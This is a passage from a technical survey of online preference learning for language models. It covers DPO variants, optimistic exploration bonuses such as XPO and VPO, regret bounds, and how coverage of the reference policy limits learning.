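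DPO replaced the policy improvement oracle. It trains the policy without a separate reward model, adjusting it until its probabilities, relative to the reference model's, predict the labels. The offline baseline ran DPO on all 77,000 comparisons. The hybrid learner used 25,000 of them in its first round and added 52,000 new ones across the second and third, so the totals were equal. For each new pair, the current policy generated one response and the initial model generated the other. Each round restarted training from the initial model and used all the data collected so far, with η = 10.

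The experiment also included two methods that use fresh samples but no new gold labels. RSO fits a reward model to the offline comparisons, draws samples that approximate the reward model's Gibbs policy, and runs DPO on them with labels from the same model. Multi-step RSO approaches the same Gibbs policy in stages.

| Method | Gold labels | Gold reward | Gold win rate against offline DPO | Gold reward on unfamiliar prompts | Average response length |
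|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 77,000 old | 2.15 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO | 77,000 old | 2.25 | 0.54 | 1.89 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 77,000 old | 2.59 | 0.63 | 2.41 | 240 |
| Hybrid | 25,000 old, 52,000 new | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

The hybrid learner achieved the highest gold reward, and each round improved on the one before at every level of KL. The DPO baseline was strong, since Xiong and colleagues used the gold reward to select its best checkpoint. But multi-step RSO achieved about 85% of the hybrid learner's gain over DPO without any new gold labels, so most of the gain may come from training on fresh samples, with new labels adding a little more.

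GPT-4, as a second judge, compared the hybrid model with offline DPO on 100 prompts. The hybrid model won 42, lost 13 and tied 45. The evidence is weaker on unfamiliar prompts, which were taken from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The paper gives a score of 0.59 on these, counting ties as half a win, but its listed wins and losses give 0.52.

Longer responses explain part of the progress between rounds, because reward models tend to score them higher. The hybrid model's average response length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 and then 263. Length probably explains less of the advantage over offline DPO, whose responses were only 22 shorter on average.

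Xiong and colleagues then moved to a stronger model, Zephyr-7B, and to the version of their algorithm that explores. In place of the enhancer, they sampled eight responses and took the one that UltraRM scored highest. They measured the result with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with its own. After three rounds the model won 30.49% of these comparisons, or 24.17% after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. By the second round it had overtaken the model trained with offline DPO. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 34.79%, but that run also had a stronger reward model and better prompts, so we can't tell from it how much the online data contributed.

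### An open recipe

Many of the same researchers published a recipe for this procedure in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). They started from Llama-3-8B and fine-tuned it themselves. They couldn't afford human labels during training, so they fitted a reward model to public preference datasets and used it to choose the winners.

They ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. For each prompt, the current policy generated eight responses (sixteen, according to another passage), half at temperature 1.0 and half at the less random 0.7. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed one pair. DPO then trained the policy on all the pairs collected so far, always with the original fine-tuned model as the reference and η = 10. Unlike Xiong and colleagues, they started each round from the previous round's model, which halved the training time with no visible loss.

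On AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, the fine-tuned model scored 10.2%, offline DPO 22.5% and the three-round version 31.3%. Meta's own chat version of the same base model scored 22.9%. Tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding showed no large losses. Dong and colleagues could raise the AlpacaEval score to 44.84%, but they didn't choose that model because its results on the academic tests fell sharply.

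Pairing the best response with the worst is an imperfect stand-in for exploration. Dong and colleagues argue that it makes the two policies differ as much as possible and that the 2023 guarantee still applies. But the guarantee requires pairs whose outcome is uncertain, and two responses can have very different rewards even when the learner can already predict which is better. Comparing them then adds little information. Because the reward model stays fixed, further rounds also provide more information only about its rankings, not about what people prefer.

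### How many updates does the theory need?

With d features, the 2023 guarantees require about d·log d rounds, with or without old data, which came to 36 rounds for ten features. Real reward models have many more features. The experiments in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) use features from the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so d = 4,096. Solving T = d·log T then gives about 43,800 rounds, which would take about 840 years at one round a week.

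The learner probably needs far fewer rounds. The number depends on how much the determinant of Σ_t can grow, and directions along which responses barely differ add little to that growth. If a few dozen directions account for most of the variation, the learner needs closer to a few hundred rounds, which is still far more than the five or six that Meta ran.

Even a learner that receives labels one at a time can update rarely. In linear bandits, a standard technique is to refit only when the determinant of Σ_t has doubled since the last update. Until then, the old matrix overstates any uncertainty by a factor of at most √2, so the regret bound grows only by a constant factor. The bound behind the elliptical potential lemma allows the determinant to double at most

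d·log₂(1 + TL²/(λd))

times, where L is again the greatest length of a feature difference. With ten features, λ = L = 1 and a million comparisons, that means at most 166 updates, and they become less frequent as the data accumulates. For dueling bandits without a KL penalty, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) reduces comparisons of several options to ordinary duels, and can handle batches by plugging in a dueling algorithm designed for them. Under a stronger assumption about the coverage of the reference policy, a 2024 algorithm for the KL-regularized problem needs only two stages of data collection.

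More frequent updates also carry a risk in practice. Asghari and colleagues used a simulated labeler, so the model could be updated after every 64 choices. They found that earlier online algorithms improved for some number of batches and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both produced a worse model than their own method.

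Frequent updates also make refitting expensive. After each of 14 equal batches, a learner that refits on everything reads 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 batches of data in total, 7.5 times as much as a single pass. If it refitted after each of 1.4 million comparisons, it would read the average comparison about 700,000 times. *One-pass* methods use each comparison once and then discard it. A simple version for linear rewards takes the feature difference z of the new pair and its label y, and sets

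θ ← θ + s·Σ_t⁻¹z·(y − σ(⟨θ,z⟩)),

where s is a step size. The last factor is the gap between the label and the predicted probability, so an expected result barely changes the estimate. The matrix Σ_t⁻¹ shortens the step in directions that the learner has already measured well. It serves as the memory of the old comparisons, and for 4,096 features it has about 17 million entries, which is small next to an eight-billion-parameter model. This works only while the features stay fixed. If training also changes the layers beneath them, Σ_t describes features that the model no longer uses, and the learner needs the old comparisons again to recompute it.

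## Optimism written into the training loss, 2024–2025

Xiong and colleagues' enhancer depends on a measure of uncertainty that is hard to get from neural networks. In May 2024, three teams independently proposed algorithms that don't need one. Many reward functions usually fit the comparisons almost equally well, and these algorithms favor one under which the best policy would have a high value. The learner gets a good policy if that optimistic estimate is right; otherwise, the policy generates the responses that the learner overrated, and the labels on them correct the mistake.

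Optimism of this kind is an old idea in bandit theory. It usually leads to optimization problems that are intractable for large models, but with a KL penalty it only requires adding one term to the DPO loss.

### DPO's link between rewards and probabilities

The Gibbs policy for a reward r is π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·exp(η r(x,a))/Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,a) = (1/η)·log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] + (1/η)·log Z(x).

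The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another:

r(x,a) − r(x,b) = (1/η)·log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − (1/η)·log[π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)].

In the three-response example with η = 2, the best policy raises the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.373 and lowers that of A from 0.7 to 0.353. Half the log-ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.658 for C and −0.342 for A. The difference is 1, which is exactly C's reward advantage over A.

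Bradley–Terry likelihoods contain only such differences, so the learner can fit a policy directly to the comparisons. If a⁺ is the winner of a comparison and a⁻ the loser, the DPO loss is

L(π) = −Σ log σ( (1/η)·log[π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)] − (1/η)·log[π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)] ).

If the policy class contains the Gibbs policy for every candidate reward, minimizing this loss is equivalent to fitting a reward by maximum likelihood and then computing its Gibbs policy, but doesn't require computing Z.

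### Deriving the bonus

The derivation is clearest in the paper by Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, which introduces an algorithm known as VPO. Let J*(r) be the value of the best policy when the reward is r, which equals (1/η)·E_x[log Z(x)]. An optimistic learner minimizes

(negative log-likelihood of r) − α·J*(r),

where α sets the strength of the optimism. As it stands, this objective has a flaw. Adding 5 to every reward raises J*(r) by 5 and leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the learner could collect as much bonus as it liked without learning anything.

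VPO therefore fixes a *calibration policy* π_cal and admits only rewards whose average under it is zero. The link between rewards and probabilities holds for every response, so we can average it over the responses of π_cal. The reward then drops out, leaving

J*(r) = −(1/η)·E_cal[log π(a|x) − log π_ref(a|x)],

where E_cal averages over prompts and over responses from π_cal. Since π_ref is fixed, the optimistic loss is, up to a constant,

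L(π) + (α/η)·E_cal[log π(a|x)].

The new term makes the calibration policy's responses less likely, which frees probability for other responses. The DPO term limits which responses can gain it, because the policy still has to predict the labels.

Suppose that π_cal is the reference policy in the three-response example. The learner's data establish that B's reward is 0.5 above A's but include no comparisons with C, so every reward for C from 0 to 1 above A's fits the data equally well. The calibrated J* is 0.048 if C's reward equals A's and 0.142 if it is 1 higher, so the optimistic learner uses the higher reward. It then generates C 37% of the time, compared with 7% for a pessimistic learner that uses the lower one.

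But the bonus doesn't rise steadily between those two values. Raising the estimated reward of a response a changes the bonus at the rate π(a) − π_cal(a), where π is the Gibbs policy for the current estimate. When C's estimated reward equals A's, π(C) is 0.074 and π_cal(C) is 0.1, so a small increase in C's estimated reward lowers the bonus. The bonus rises only once C's estimated lead over A passes about 0.16. A learner that changes its estimate in small steps could start below that point and end up with a low estimate for C, although the optimistic estimate is a high one.

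### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, gave the strongest guarantee of the three teams. Their algorithm, XPO, begins with the reference policy and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt x.
2. Sample a¹ from the current policy and a² from the reference policy.
3. Ask the labeler which is better, and add the comparison to the dataset.
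4. Choose the policy that minimizes L(π) + α·Σ log π(a²|x), where the sum runs over all the reference policy's responses so far.

(This α includes the factor 1/η.) After the last round, the learner uses validation data to pick the best policy from all rounds. The reference policy's response is both the opponent in the comparison and a sample for the bonus, so exploration requires no extra text generation. Apart from the choice of opponent, XPO differs from online DPO by one line of code.

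Online DPO samples both responses from the current policy and explores only by chance. Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail even with only two possible responses. If η is above about 11.5, some reference policy produces the better response so rarely that, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½·exp(η/8) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. At η = 80, that is about 11,000 rounds.

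How quickly XPO learns depends on the *coverability* of the policy class Π. For a single prompt, this is

C_cov = min over μ of max over π and a of π(a)/μ(a),

where μ can be any distribution over responses and π any policy in the class. It measures how well the best possible data source would cover every policy that the learner might consider. The learner doesn't need to know that source.

Across the three policies in the earlier table (the reference and the optima at η = 2 and η = 10), the highest probabilities of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.274 and 0.986. The best μ is proportional to these numbers, and C_cov is their sum, 1.96. If μ had to be the reference policy, the largest ratio would be 0.986/0.1, or about 9.9. In general, C_cov is at most the number of possible responses, however badly the reference policy covers them, so with two responses it is at most 2. This bound is useless for language,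 but C_cov can be far smaller if the policies in the class overlap.

The guarantee assumes that the class of N policies contains the optimal one. It also assumes that (1/η)·log(π/π_ref) stays between −V and V, where V is typically about as large as the reward range. If rewards lie between 0 and B, then after T comparisons XPO's best policy falls short of the optimum by at most about

(V + B)·e^(2B)·√(C_cov·log N/T),

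up to logarithmic factors. Reaching an accuracy of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, as in 2023. The improvement lies in what multiplies that rate. The bound has no explicit factor exponential in η, so it can remain useful when the penalty is weak and the policy has to move far from the reference.

The proof starts from the error in the reward that a policy implies, e(a) = (1/η)·log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − r(a). For a single prompt, the DPO identity gives

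J(π*) − J(π) = E_π[e] − E_ref[e] + (1/η)·E_ref[log π − log π*].

As a check, let π be the reference policy in the three-response example at η = 2. The first two terms cancel, and the last is 0.142, which matches the shortfall found earlier.

The last term contains the same quantity as XPO's bonus. The optimal policy is one of the candidates in step 4, and it predicts the labels as well as any policy can, apart from noise. The learner chooses a different policy only if that policy's combined loss is no higher than the optimal policy's. Any policy the learner picks must therefore have a small last term, a small error on past comparisons, or a trade-off between the two that the noise allows.

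The remaining term, E_π[e] − E_ref[e], is the error in predicting the next comparison, which is between the current policy and the reference. Coverability limits how often this error can be large. A new policy can make large errors only on responses that earlier policies rarely produced, and the class can't keep producing such responses because every policy stays within a factor C_cov of the same distribution μ. Ignoring logarithms and factors of B, the average shortfall over T rounds is at most about α·C_cov + log N/(α·T), with α suitably rescaled. The best α makes the two terms equal, which gives the square root in the theorem.

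All of this assumes the learner finds the exact minimum in step 4. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the problem non-convex, as in the example with C. They expect it to become harder to solve as the penalty weakens, although they designed XPO for weak penalties.

### How VPO and SELM differ

VPO allows any fixed calibration policy π_cal, and it samples both responses from the current policy. Its guarantee covers linear rewards with d features. If the parameter vector has length at most B, VPO's regret is at most about e^(2B+ηB)·√(κdT), where κ is the largest ratio of π_cal's probability for a response to π_ref's. With B = 1 and η = 10, the exponential factor is about 163,000. Reversing the sign of the bonus makes the calibration policy's responses more likely and turns VPO into a pessimistic algorithm for offline data.

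*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same loss as XPO in a different way. Its method, SELM, adds a term to the objective: the highest value any policy could achieve of its reward minus the reference policy's reward, minus the KL penalty. Subtracting the reference policy's reward removes the unknown constant, just as calibration with π_cal = π_ref does.

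SELM as trained departs further from the theory. It splits an existing preference dataset into three parts, one for each round. For every prompt, the current model writes a new response, a small ranking model ranks it against the two responses in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three form the training pair. The newly trained model then becomes the reference for the next round, so the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the previous round's model rather than the initial one.

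| | Responses compared | Responses the bonus makes less likely | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | One from the current policy, one from the reference | The reference policy's | Shortfall of order √(C_cov·log N/T), times a factor exponential in B |
| VPO | Two from the current policy | The calibration policy's | Regret of order √(κdT), times a factor exponential in B and η |
| SELM, as trained | One from the current model, ranked with two from a dataset | The previous round's model's | √T regret, but only for a variant closer to XPO |

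All three papers found some improvement over training without a bonus.

### Why large reward gaps cost so much

XPO's bound on the shortfall includes a factor of e^(2B), which multiplies the number of comparisons by e^(4B). This multiplier is about 55 when B = 1 and about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ when B = 10.

It comes from the flattening of the logistic curve, whose slope γ at a reward gap of B falls from about 0.197 at B = 1 to about 0.000045 at B = 10. A few dozen comparisons are usually enough to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, because the response with the higher reward wins 73% of the time when the gap is 1, while either response wins 50% of the time when the gap is 0. Telling a gap of 9 from a gap of 10 is much harder. The weaker response wins about once in 8,100 comparisons at a gap of 9 and once in 22,000 at a gap of 10, so the learner may see tens of thousands of identical results before it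 can distinguish them.

Such gaps are plausible. When a question has one correct answer, labelers will choose it almost every time, and a 99% win rate under the Bradley–Terry model requires a reward gap of about 4.6. Xie and colleagues called the exponential factor an intrinsic feature of the model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an algorithm can avoid this scaling by choosing better opponents. Suppose the current policy writes a response 1 point worse than the best one. Against an opponent of equal strength, this response wins 50% of the time and the best response would win 73%. Against an opponent 10 points weaker, both win more than 99.99% of the time, and their win rates differ by only 0.003 percentage points. The difference is about 8,000 times larger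 against the equal opponent. XPO always uses the reference policy as the opponent, so its comparisons become less informative as the learner improves.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, makes two changes. Its bonus favors policies that could have a high *win rate* against the current opponent, instead of a high reward. And it replaces the opponent from time to time:

1. Use the reference policy as the first opponent.
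2. Run T rounds of optimistic learning against that opponent, and take a policy at random from those rounds.
3. Make this policy the next opponent, and repeat for about B stages.

Within a stage, the learner's regret in win rate grows like √(dT), with no exponential factor, because win rates can't exceed 1 and the learner observes them directly. If the opponent is far below the best response, matching the best response's win rate against it means beating it most of the time, so each stage gains a roughly constant amount of reward. After about B stages, the opponent is good enough for a different argument. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response a is at most 1 point better than its opponent b, then

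r(a*) − r(a) ≤ 20B·[P(a* beats b) − P(a beats b)],

where a* is the best response. A small gap in win rate now implies a small gap in reward. The total is about d·B⁷·log N/ε² comparisons, with N now the number of candidate reward functions. At B = 10, the factor B⁷ is ten million, against 2.4 × 10¹⁷ for XPO.

However, the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The SE-POPO theorem is about reward without the KL penalty, and it requires η to grow faster than √T, so that the penalty fades as training continues. Its main version also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features of the pair. The theorem doesn't establish how many comparisons a learner needs when the penalty is fixed and rewards are large.

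SE-POPO's bonus requires fresh samples from the policy during each update, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. The version they ran drops that part and only makes the opponent's responses less likely, much like XPO's bonus. Longer responses tend to have lower probability, so a bonus that rewards low probability can also make the model wordier. Responses averaged 2,257 in length with iterative DPO, 2,346 with XPO and 2,358 with SE-POPO.

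### Bonuses that lead to the wrong comparisons

In September 2025, Li and Yan proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the algorithms can take as long as the exponential factors in the 2024 bounds imply, so those factors are not just a weakness of the proofs. This can happen because the bonus may target one uncertainty while the comparisons reduce another.

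Their example for VPO has three responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each the same probability, and the calibration policy puts more than half its weight on the good one. VPO's bonus favors rewards that are high relative to the calibration policy's, so until the good response has appeared in a comparison, the learner assumes the other two are better. It then samples both responses from its own policy, so it compares the two bad ones with each other and learns nothing about how they compare with the good one.

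Its probability of writing the good response is at most exp(−η·B), where B is the largest reward the learner considers possible. With probability at least 16%, every policy after the first falls short by at least 1/2 for the first ½·exp(η·B) rounds. When η·B = 10, that is again about 11,000 rounds.

Sampling the second response from the reference policy, as XPO does, fixes this example but fails on another. In the second example, the reference policy almost always writes a response with reward 0. Two rare responses, each with probability 1/κ under the reference policy, have rewards B and B − 2. Both beat the common response nearly every time, so the learner can't determine which of them is better. With κ = 10,000 and B = 10, it can remain at least 0.01 below the optimum for 10,000 rounds with probability at least 1/64.

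Li and Yan propose comparing each policy with the previous one and using the latest policy as the calibration policy for the next update. The bonus then concerns uncertainty relative to the current policy, which the next comparison tests. Like SE-POPO, the algorithm uses stronger opponents as it improves, but it changes them every round.

Its regret is of order T^((1+η)/(1+2η)) and depends only polynomially on B and the number of responses A. The exponent of T is 0.6 at η = 2 and about 0.52 at η = 10. The bound also contains κ^(1/η), where κ now measures how strongly the reference policy can favor a response people clearly dislike over one they prefer.

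A stronger penalty makes this bound worse, with the exponent approaching 1 as η shrinks, although a strong penalty should make learning easier. Other optimistic algorithms use the penalty to reduce regret to order log T. Li and Yan conjecture that the exponential factors cannot be removed without a slower rate. The analysis covers only a single prompt and treats every response separately. One term in the bound is of order A²√T, so with just 1,000 possible responses the guarantee is uninformative until about 10¹² rounds. The examples are therefore more useful for language models than the new bound, because they identify bad ways of pairing responses.

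### Does the bonus cancel itself out?

Li, Oh and Li (2025) raise a more basic objection in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They prove that, without a calibration policy, the bonus J*(r) doesn't change the learned policy at all under the usual reverse KL penalty. VPO's calibration removes this flaw. A learner could otherwise raise the bonus by adding a constant to every reward, without changing its policy. In DPO's terms, replacing the reward by (1/η)·log(π/π_ref) makes Z equal to 1, so the bonus is (1/η)·log 1 = 0 for every policy.

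With some other penalties, the uncalibrated bonus works against exploration. For the forward KL, the bonus is proportional to E_ref[log(π/π_ref)], which is largest when π equals π_ref, so maximizing it pulls the policy back toward responses the reference model already prefers. XPO contains the same expression with the opposite sign.

The objection therefore applies more to the general formula that inspired the 2024 algorithms than to the algorithms themselves. VPO rules out the added constants, and SELM subtracts the reference policy's reward. Li, Oh and Li accept that the losses the three teams use encourage exploration, and they classify all three losses as special cases of their own "general exploratory bonus". None of the teams appears to have published a reply, but VPO's calibration step had dealt with the problem more than a year before the objection was raised.

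Their own definition of optimism is also open to question. A bonus counts as optimistic if it pushes the policy hardest toward responses that earlier policies rarely generated, and in practice they use the reference policy in place of those earlier policies. One version penalizes the average of π(a|x) over the reference policy's responses, so the downward push on each response is proportional to its probability under the reference policy. Their theorem shows that such bonuses fit the definition but doesn't bound the regret. A response can also be rare without being uncertain. For example, the reference policy hardly ever generates gibberish, but a few comparisons are enough to learn that it loses to other responses.

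## Coverage of the reference policy as the limit on learning

Most of the algorithms so far sample their first responses from the reference policy. If that policy almost never produces a good response, learning is slow to start. The delay depends on coverage, which theorists measure in several ways.

### Four measures of coverage

The ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) is the number of times more often π writes a response than the reference policy does. *Global coverage* is the largest ratio that any policy could have:

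C_glo = max over π, x and a of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x).

Since π could be a policy that always outputs a, this maximum equals 1 divided by the smallest probability the reference policy assigns to any response. *KL-ball coverage* takes the same maximum, but only over policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most a radius ρ. *Single-policy coverage* uses only the optimal policy π*.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, compare errors instead of probabilities. Their coefficient is

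D² = max over R₁, R₂, x and a of (R₁(x,a) − R₂(x,a))² / E_ref[(R₁ − R₂)²],

where R₁ and R₂ are any two candidate reward functions. If D² is 10, a fitted reward with a mean squared error of 0.001 on the reference policy's responses has a squared error of at most 0.01 on any response. (This version is for numerical ratings, not comparisons.)

Adding a fourth response, D, to the earlier example with η = 2 shows how the measures differ. D has reward 0, and the reference policy produces it with probability 1/10,000, which is subtracted from A's probability.

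| Measure | Value | Response that determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | 10,000 | D |
| KL-ball coverage, radius 0.335 | about 610 | D |
| Single-policy coverage | 3.7 | C |
| D², if rewards are an unknown multiple of known scores 0, 0.5, 1 and 0 | 6.7 | C |
| D², if each response has its own unknown reward | 10,000 | D |

The radius 0.335 is the optimal policy's KL from the reference policy, but the ball also contains a policy that writes response D 6% of the time. The coverage coefficient D² depends on how the learner generalizes. With known scores, the learner has only one number to estimate and can do so from comparisons of A, B and C. For linear rewards with d features, a well-designed source of responses reduces D² to about d, however many responses there are. The same paper gives an algorithm for which D² adds to the number of comparisons needed instead of multiplying it.

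When each response has its own reward, learning about a rare response takes many labels. One pair in 5,000 from the reference policy includes D. Estimating D's win rate to within about five percentage points takes 100 duels involving D, which requires about 500,000 labels, nearly all for pairs without D.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that no method can avoid this dependence on coverage if all its pairs come from the reference policy. In their hard case, the target policy is nearly uniform over d responses, but the reference policy favors one of them by a factor of e^R. With d = 10 and R = 5, the reference policy produces that response 94% of the time, so 89% of pairs compare it with itself. After n comparisons, the KL error is at least of order C/n, where the coverage coefficient C grows like e^R.

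An online learner faces the same problem at the start, as Xie and colleagues showed with a two-response example for online DPO. Optimistic algorithms can do better if coverability is low, but they still have to generate a response before a labeler can judge it, so coverage also affects computing time.

### What offline DPO cannot control

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used coverage to explain why DPO on a fixed dataset often does worse than reinforcement learning with a reward model. Both methods learn from the same fixed set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning is online here only in the sense that it generates new responses during training and the reward model scores them; nobody labels new pairs.

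The counterexample has one prompt and three responses. The reference policy generates y₁ and y₂ but never y₃, so the data contain no comparisons with y₃. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio π(y₁)/π(y₂). Moving 90% of the optimal policy's probability to y₃ while keeping that ratio leaves the loss unchanged, but the KL divergence from the reference policy becomes infinite and the regularized value becomes −∞.

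Song and colleagues show that the same failure can occur under a stricter assumption, that the reward implied by the DPO policy, including its constant, has a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference policy's responses. The policy can still understate both rewards by √ε, which leaves a share 1 − exp(−η√ε) of its probability for y₃. At η = 10, an error of 0.01 in each reward lets the policy put 9.5% of its probability on y₃, which the data never covered. A similar argument applies to IPO, another offline method. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall is at most of order C_glo·√ε.

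For the reinforcement learner, Song and colleagues assume that the fitted reward r̂ lies between −R′ and R′. Its Gibbs policy π̂ scores at least as well under r̂ as the reference policy does, so

E_π̂[r̂] − (1/η)·KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂], and therefore KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ 2ηR′.

The policy thus stays inside a KL ball, whose coverage coefficient is C_KL. A reward error averaged over the policy's responses is at most C_KL times the same error averaged over the reference policy's responses, so the shortfall is at most of order C_KL·√ε. In the counterexample, the Gibbs policy gives y₃ probability zero, because it multiplies the reference policy's probability of zero by a finite number.

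This advantage can be small for a language model, which gives every response some probability. A policy that outputs a rare response a with probability p and otherwise copies the reference policy has a KL of at most p·log(1/π_ref(a)), so a ball of radius ρ contains such a policy with p = ρ/log(1/π_ref(a)). With η = 10 and R′ = 1, the radius is 20. If a has reference probability e⁻⁷⁰, the KL-ball coefficient is then smaller than the global one by a factor of at most 3.5, and both are extremely large.

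The limit on probability ratios noted by Wu and colleagues better explains the difference. If rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the ratio is at most exp(2ηR′), however rare the response. In this example that limit is about 5 × 10⁸, while the global coverage coefficient is e⁷⁰, or about 10³⁰. The reward implied by a DPO policy has no such bound. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is too weak for this kind of learner, because a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy can still have very large probability ratios, but they don't prove that KL-ball coverage is necessary.

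### HyPO

A method that never samples from the trained policy can't measure its reverse KL. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, adds this measurement to DPO by minimizing

L(π) + λ·KL(π‖π_ref),

where L is the DPO loss on the old comparisons. At each step, the current policy also writes new responses, and the learner uses their log-ratios to estimate the gradient of the KL term. HyPO needs no reward model and no new labels.

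In a summarization test with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, judged by GPT-4, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and DPO 44.4%. The KL from the reference was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. HyPO also drifted less from the reference than DPO when training ran for five passes over the summarization data.

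These results support the claim that DPO fails to control KL. But PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method, still had a higher win rate in summarization, so controlling KL doesn't fully explain PPO's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

Their simulations illustrate how much learning depends on generalization. In one, there were 100 responses with 16 shared features, and the 10,000 comparisons covered only half of the responses, excluding the best one. DPO and reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely, even though the winning responses in the data became less likely. In another simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO again moved probability to responses outside the data, but it had no information about which of them were good. Unlike probability ratios alone, D² can distinguish these two cases.

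### How coverage can improve

Coverage also changes during training if the learner samples from its latest policy. Kim and colleagues analyze an online DPO algorithm with no exploration bonus. In each round, the current policy generates both responses to every prompt, a labeler compares them, and the learner fits a new policy only to that round's comparisons. The reference policy in the DPO loss stays fixed.

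They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and policies of the form

π_θ(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x)·exp(⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩),

with feature vectors of length at most 1 and θ of length at most R. The optimal policy has this form for some θ*, which equals η times the reward's parameter vector. Its responses must also vary in every feature direction: the smallest eigenvalue of their feature covariance is at least λ > 0.

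Let V(π) be the covariance of the features of π's responses, averaged over prompts. A policy covers π* with coefficient C if V(π*) is at most C·V(π) in every direction. Let C(r) be the worst such coefficient among policies whose parameters lie within a distance r of θ*. At that distance, no response's probability can differ from its probability under π* by more than a factor of e^(2r), so C(r) is at most e^(2r) and C(0) = 1. (A technical assumption also limits how irregularly C(r) can grow.)

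With high probability, if one round's policy is within r_k of the target, the next is within r_{k+1}, where

r_{k+1}² ≈ A·C(r_k)/n.

Here n is the batch size and A contains the other factors. A better policy generates more informative pairs, which further improve the next policy.

For example, with A = 1, the bound C(r) = e^(2r), a starting distance of 5 and batches of 22,026 (about e¹⁰) comparisons, the distance falls to 1 after one round, 0.018 after two and 0.0069 after three. An offline learner with the same total of about 66,000 comparisons reaches only 0.58, and would need about 470 million to reach 0.0069.

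After the third round, progress almost stops. C(r) is close to 1 by then, and the batch size sets a floor of about √(A/n). The exponential convergence that Kim and colleagues prove holds only down to this floor. To bring the parameter error to ε, with rewards of bounded size, online DPO needs about

max(R²/ε², C(R)·log(R/ε))

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Offline DPO needs at least about C(R)/ε². Sampling from the latest policy therefore doesn't remove the cost of poor initial coverage, but the learner pays it only during the early rounds. The accuracy term no longer includes it.

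The theorem's constants are large. With ten features and the most favorable λ, it requires batch sizes above about 280,000 times C(R). C(R) itself can be exponential in R, so with small batches, learning may never get past the first round. The result is therefore consistent with Xie and colleagues' example of slow online DPO.

A variant avoids both C(R) and λ by drawing half of its data from a fixed distribution chosen to cover every feature direction. It needs only two rounds, while Xiong and colleagues' algorithm needs roughly d. But computing the distribution requires solving a design problem over all responses for every prompt, which is impractical for language.

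The experiments match the prediction. In summarization with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, online DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data stopped improving after one pass and then got worse. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%.

The online learner received new labels every round, five times as many in the summarization test, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. A fairer baseline would have used the same number of labeled pairs from the initial policy. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure coverage directly.

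### How coverage can collapse

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that coverage can get exponentially worse during training, even while the expected reward rises. They measure coverage by averaging 1/π(best responses) over prompts, which gives the average number of attempts the policy needs to write a best response.

The construction has a single prompt. The target accuracy ε is the shortfall in plain reward that the learner will accept. The best response has reward 1 and initial probability 1/6, so the initial model takes only six attempts on average to produce it. A second response has reward 1 − 3ε and initial probability 1/3. About 1/ε responses with reward 0 share the remaining probability of 1/2.

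The learner uses REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with exact gradients, so sampling noise plays no part. Every response has its own score θ_i, and its probability is proportional to exp(θ_i). Without a KL penalty, each step raises the score by

α·π(i)·(r(i) − J),

where α is the learning rate and J is now the expected reward. The factor π(i) causes the trouble. At the start J is about 0.5, so the best response's score rises by α·(1/6)·0.5 = 0.083α and the second one's by about 0.167α. The second response grows faster although its reward is slightly lower, simply because the policy writes it more often.

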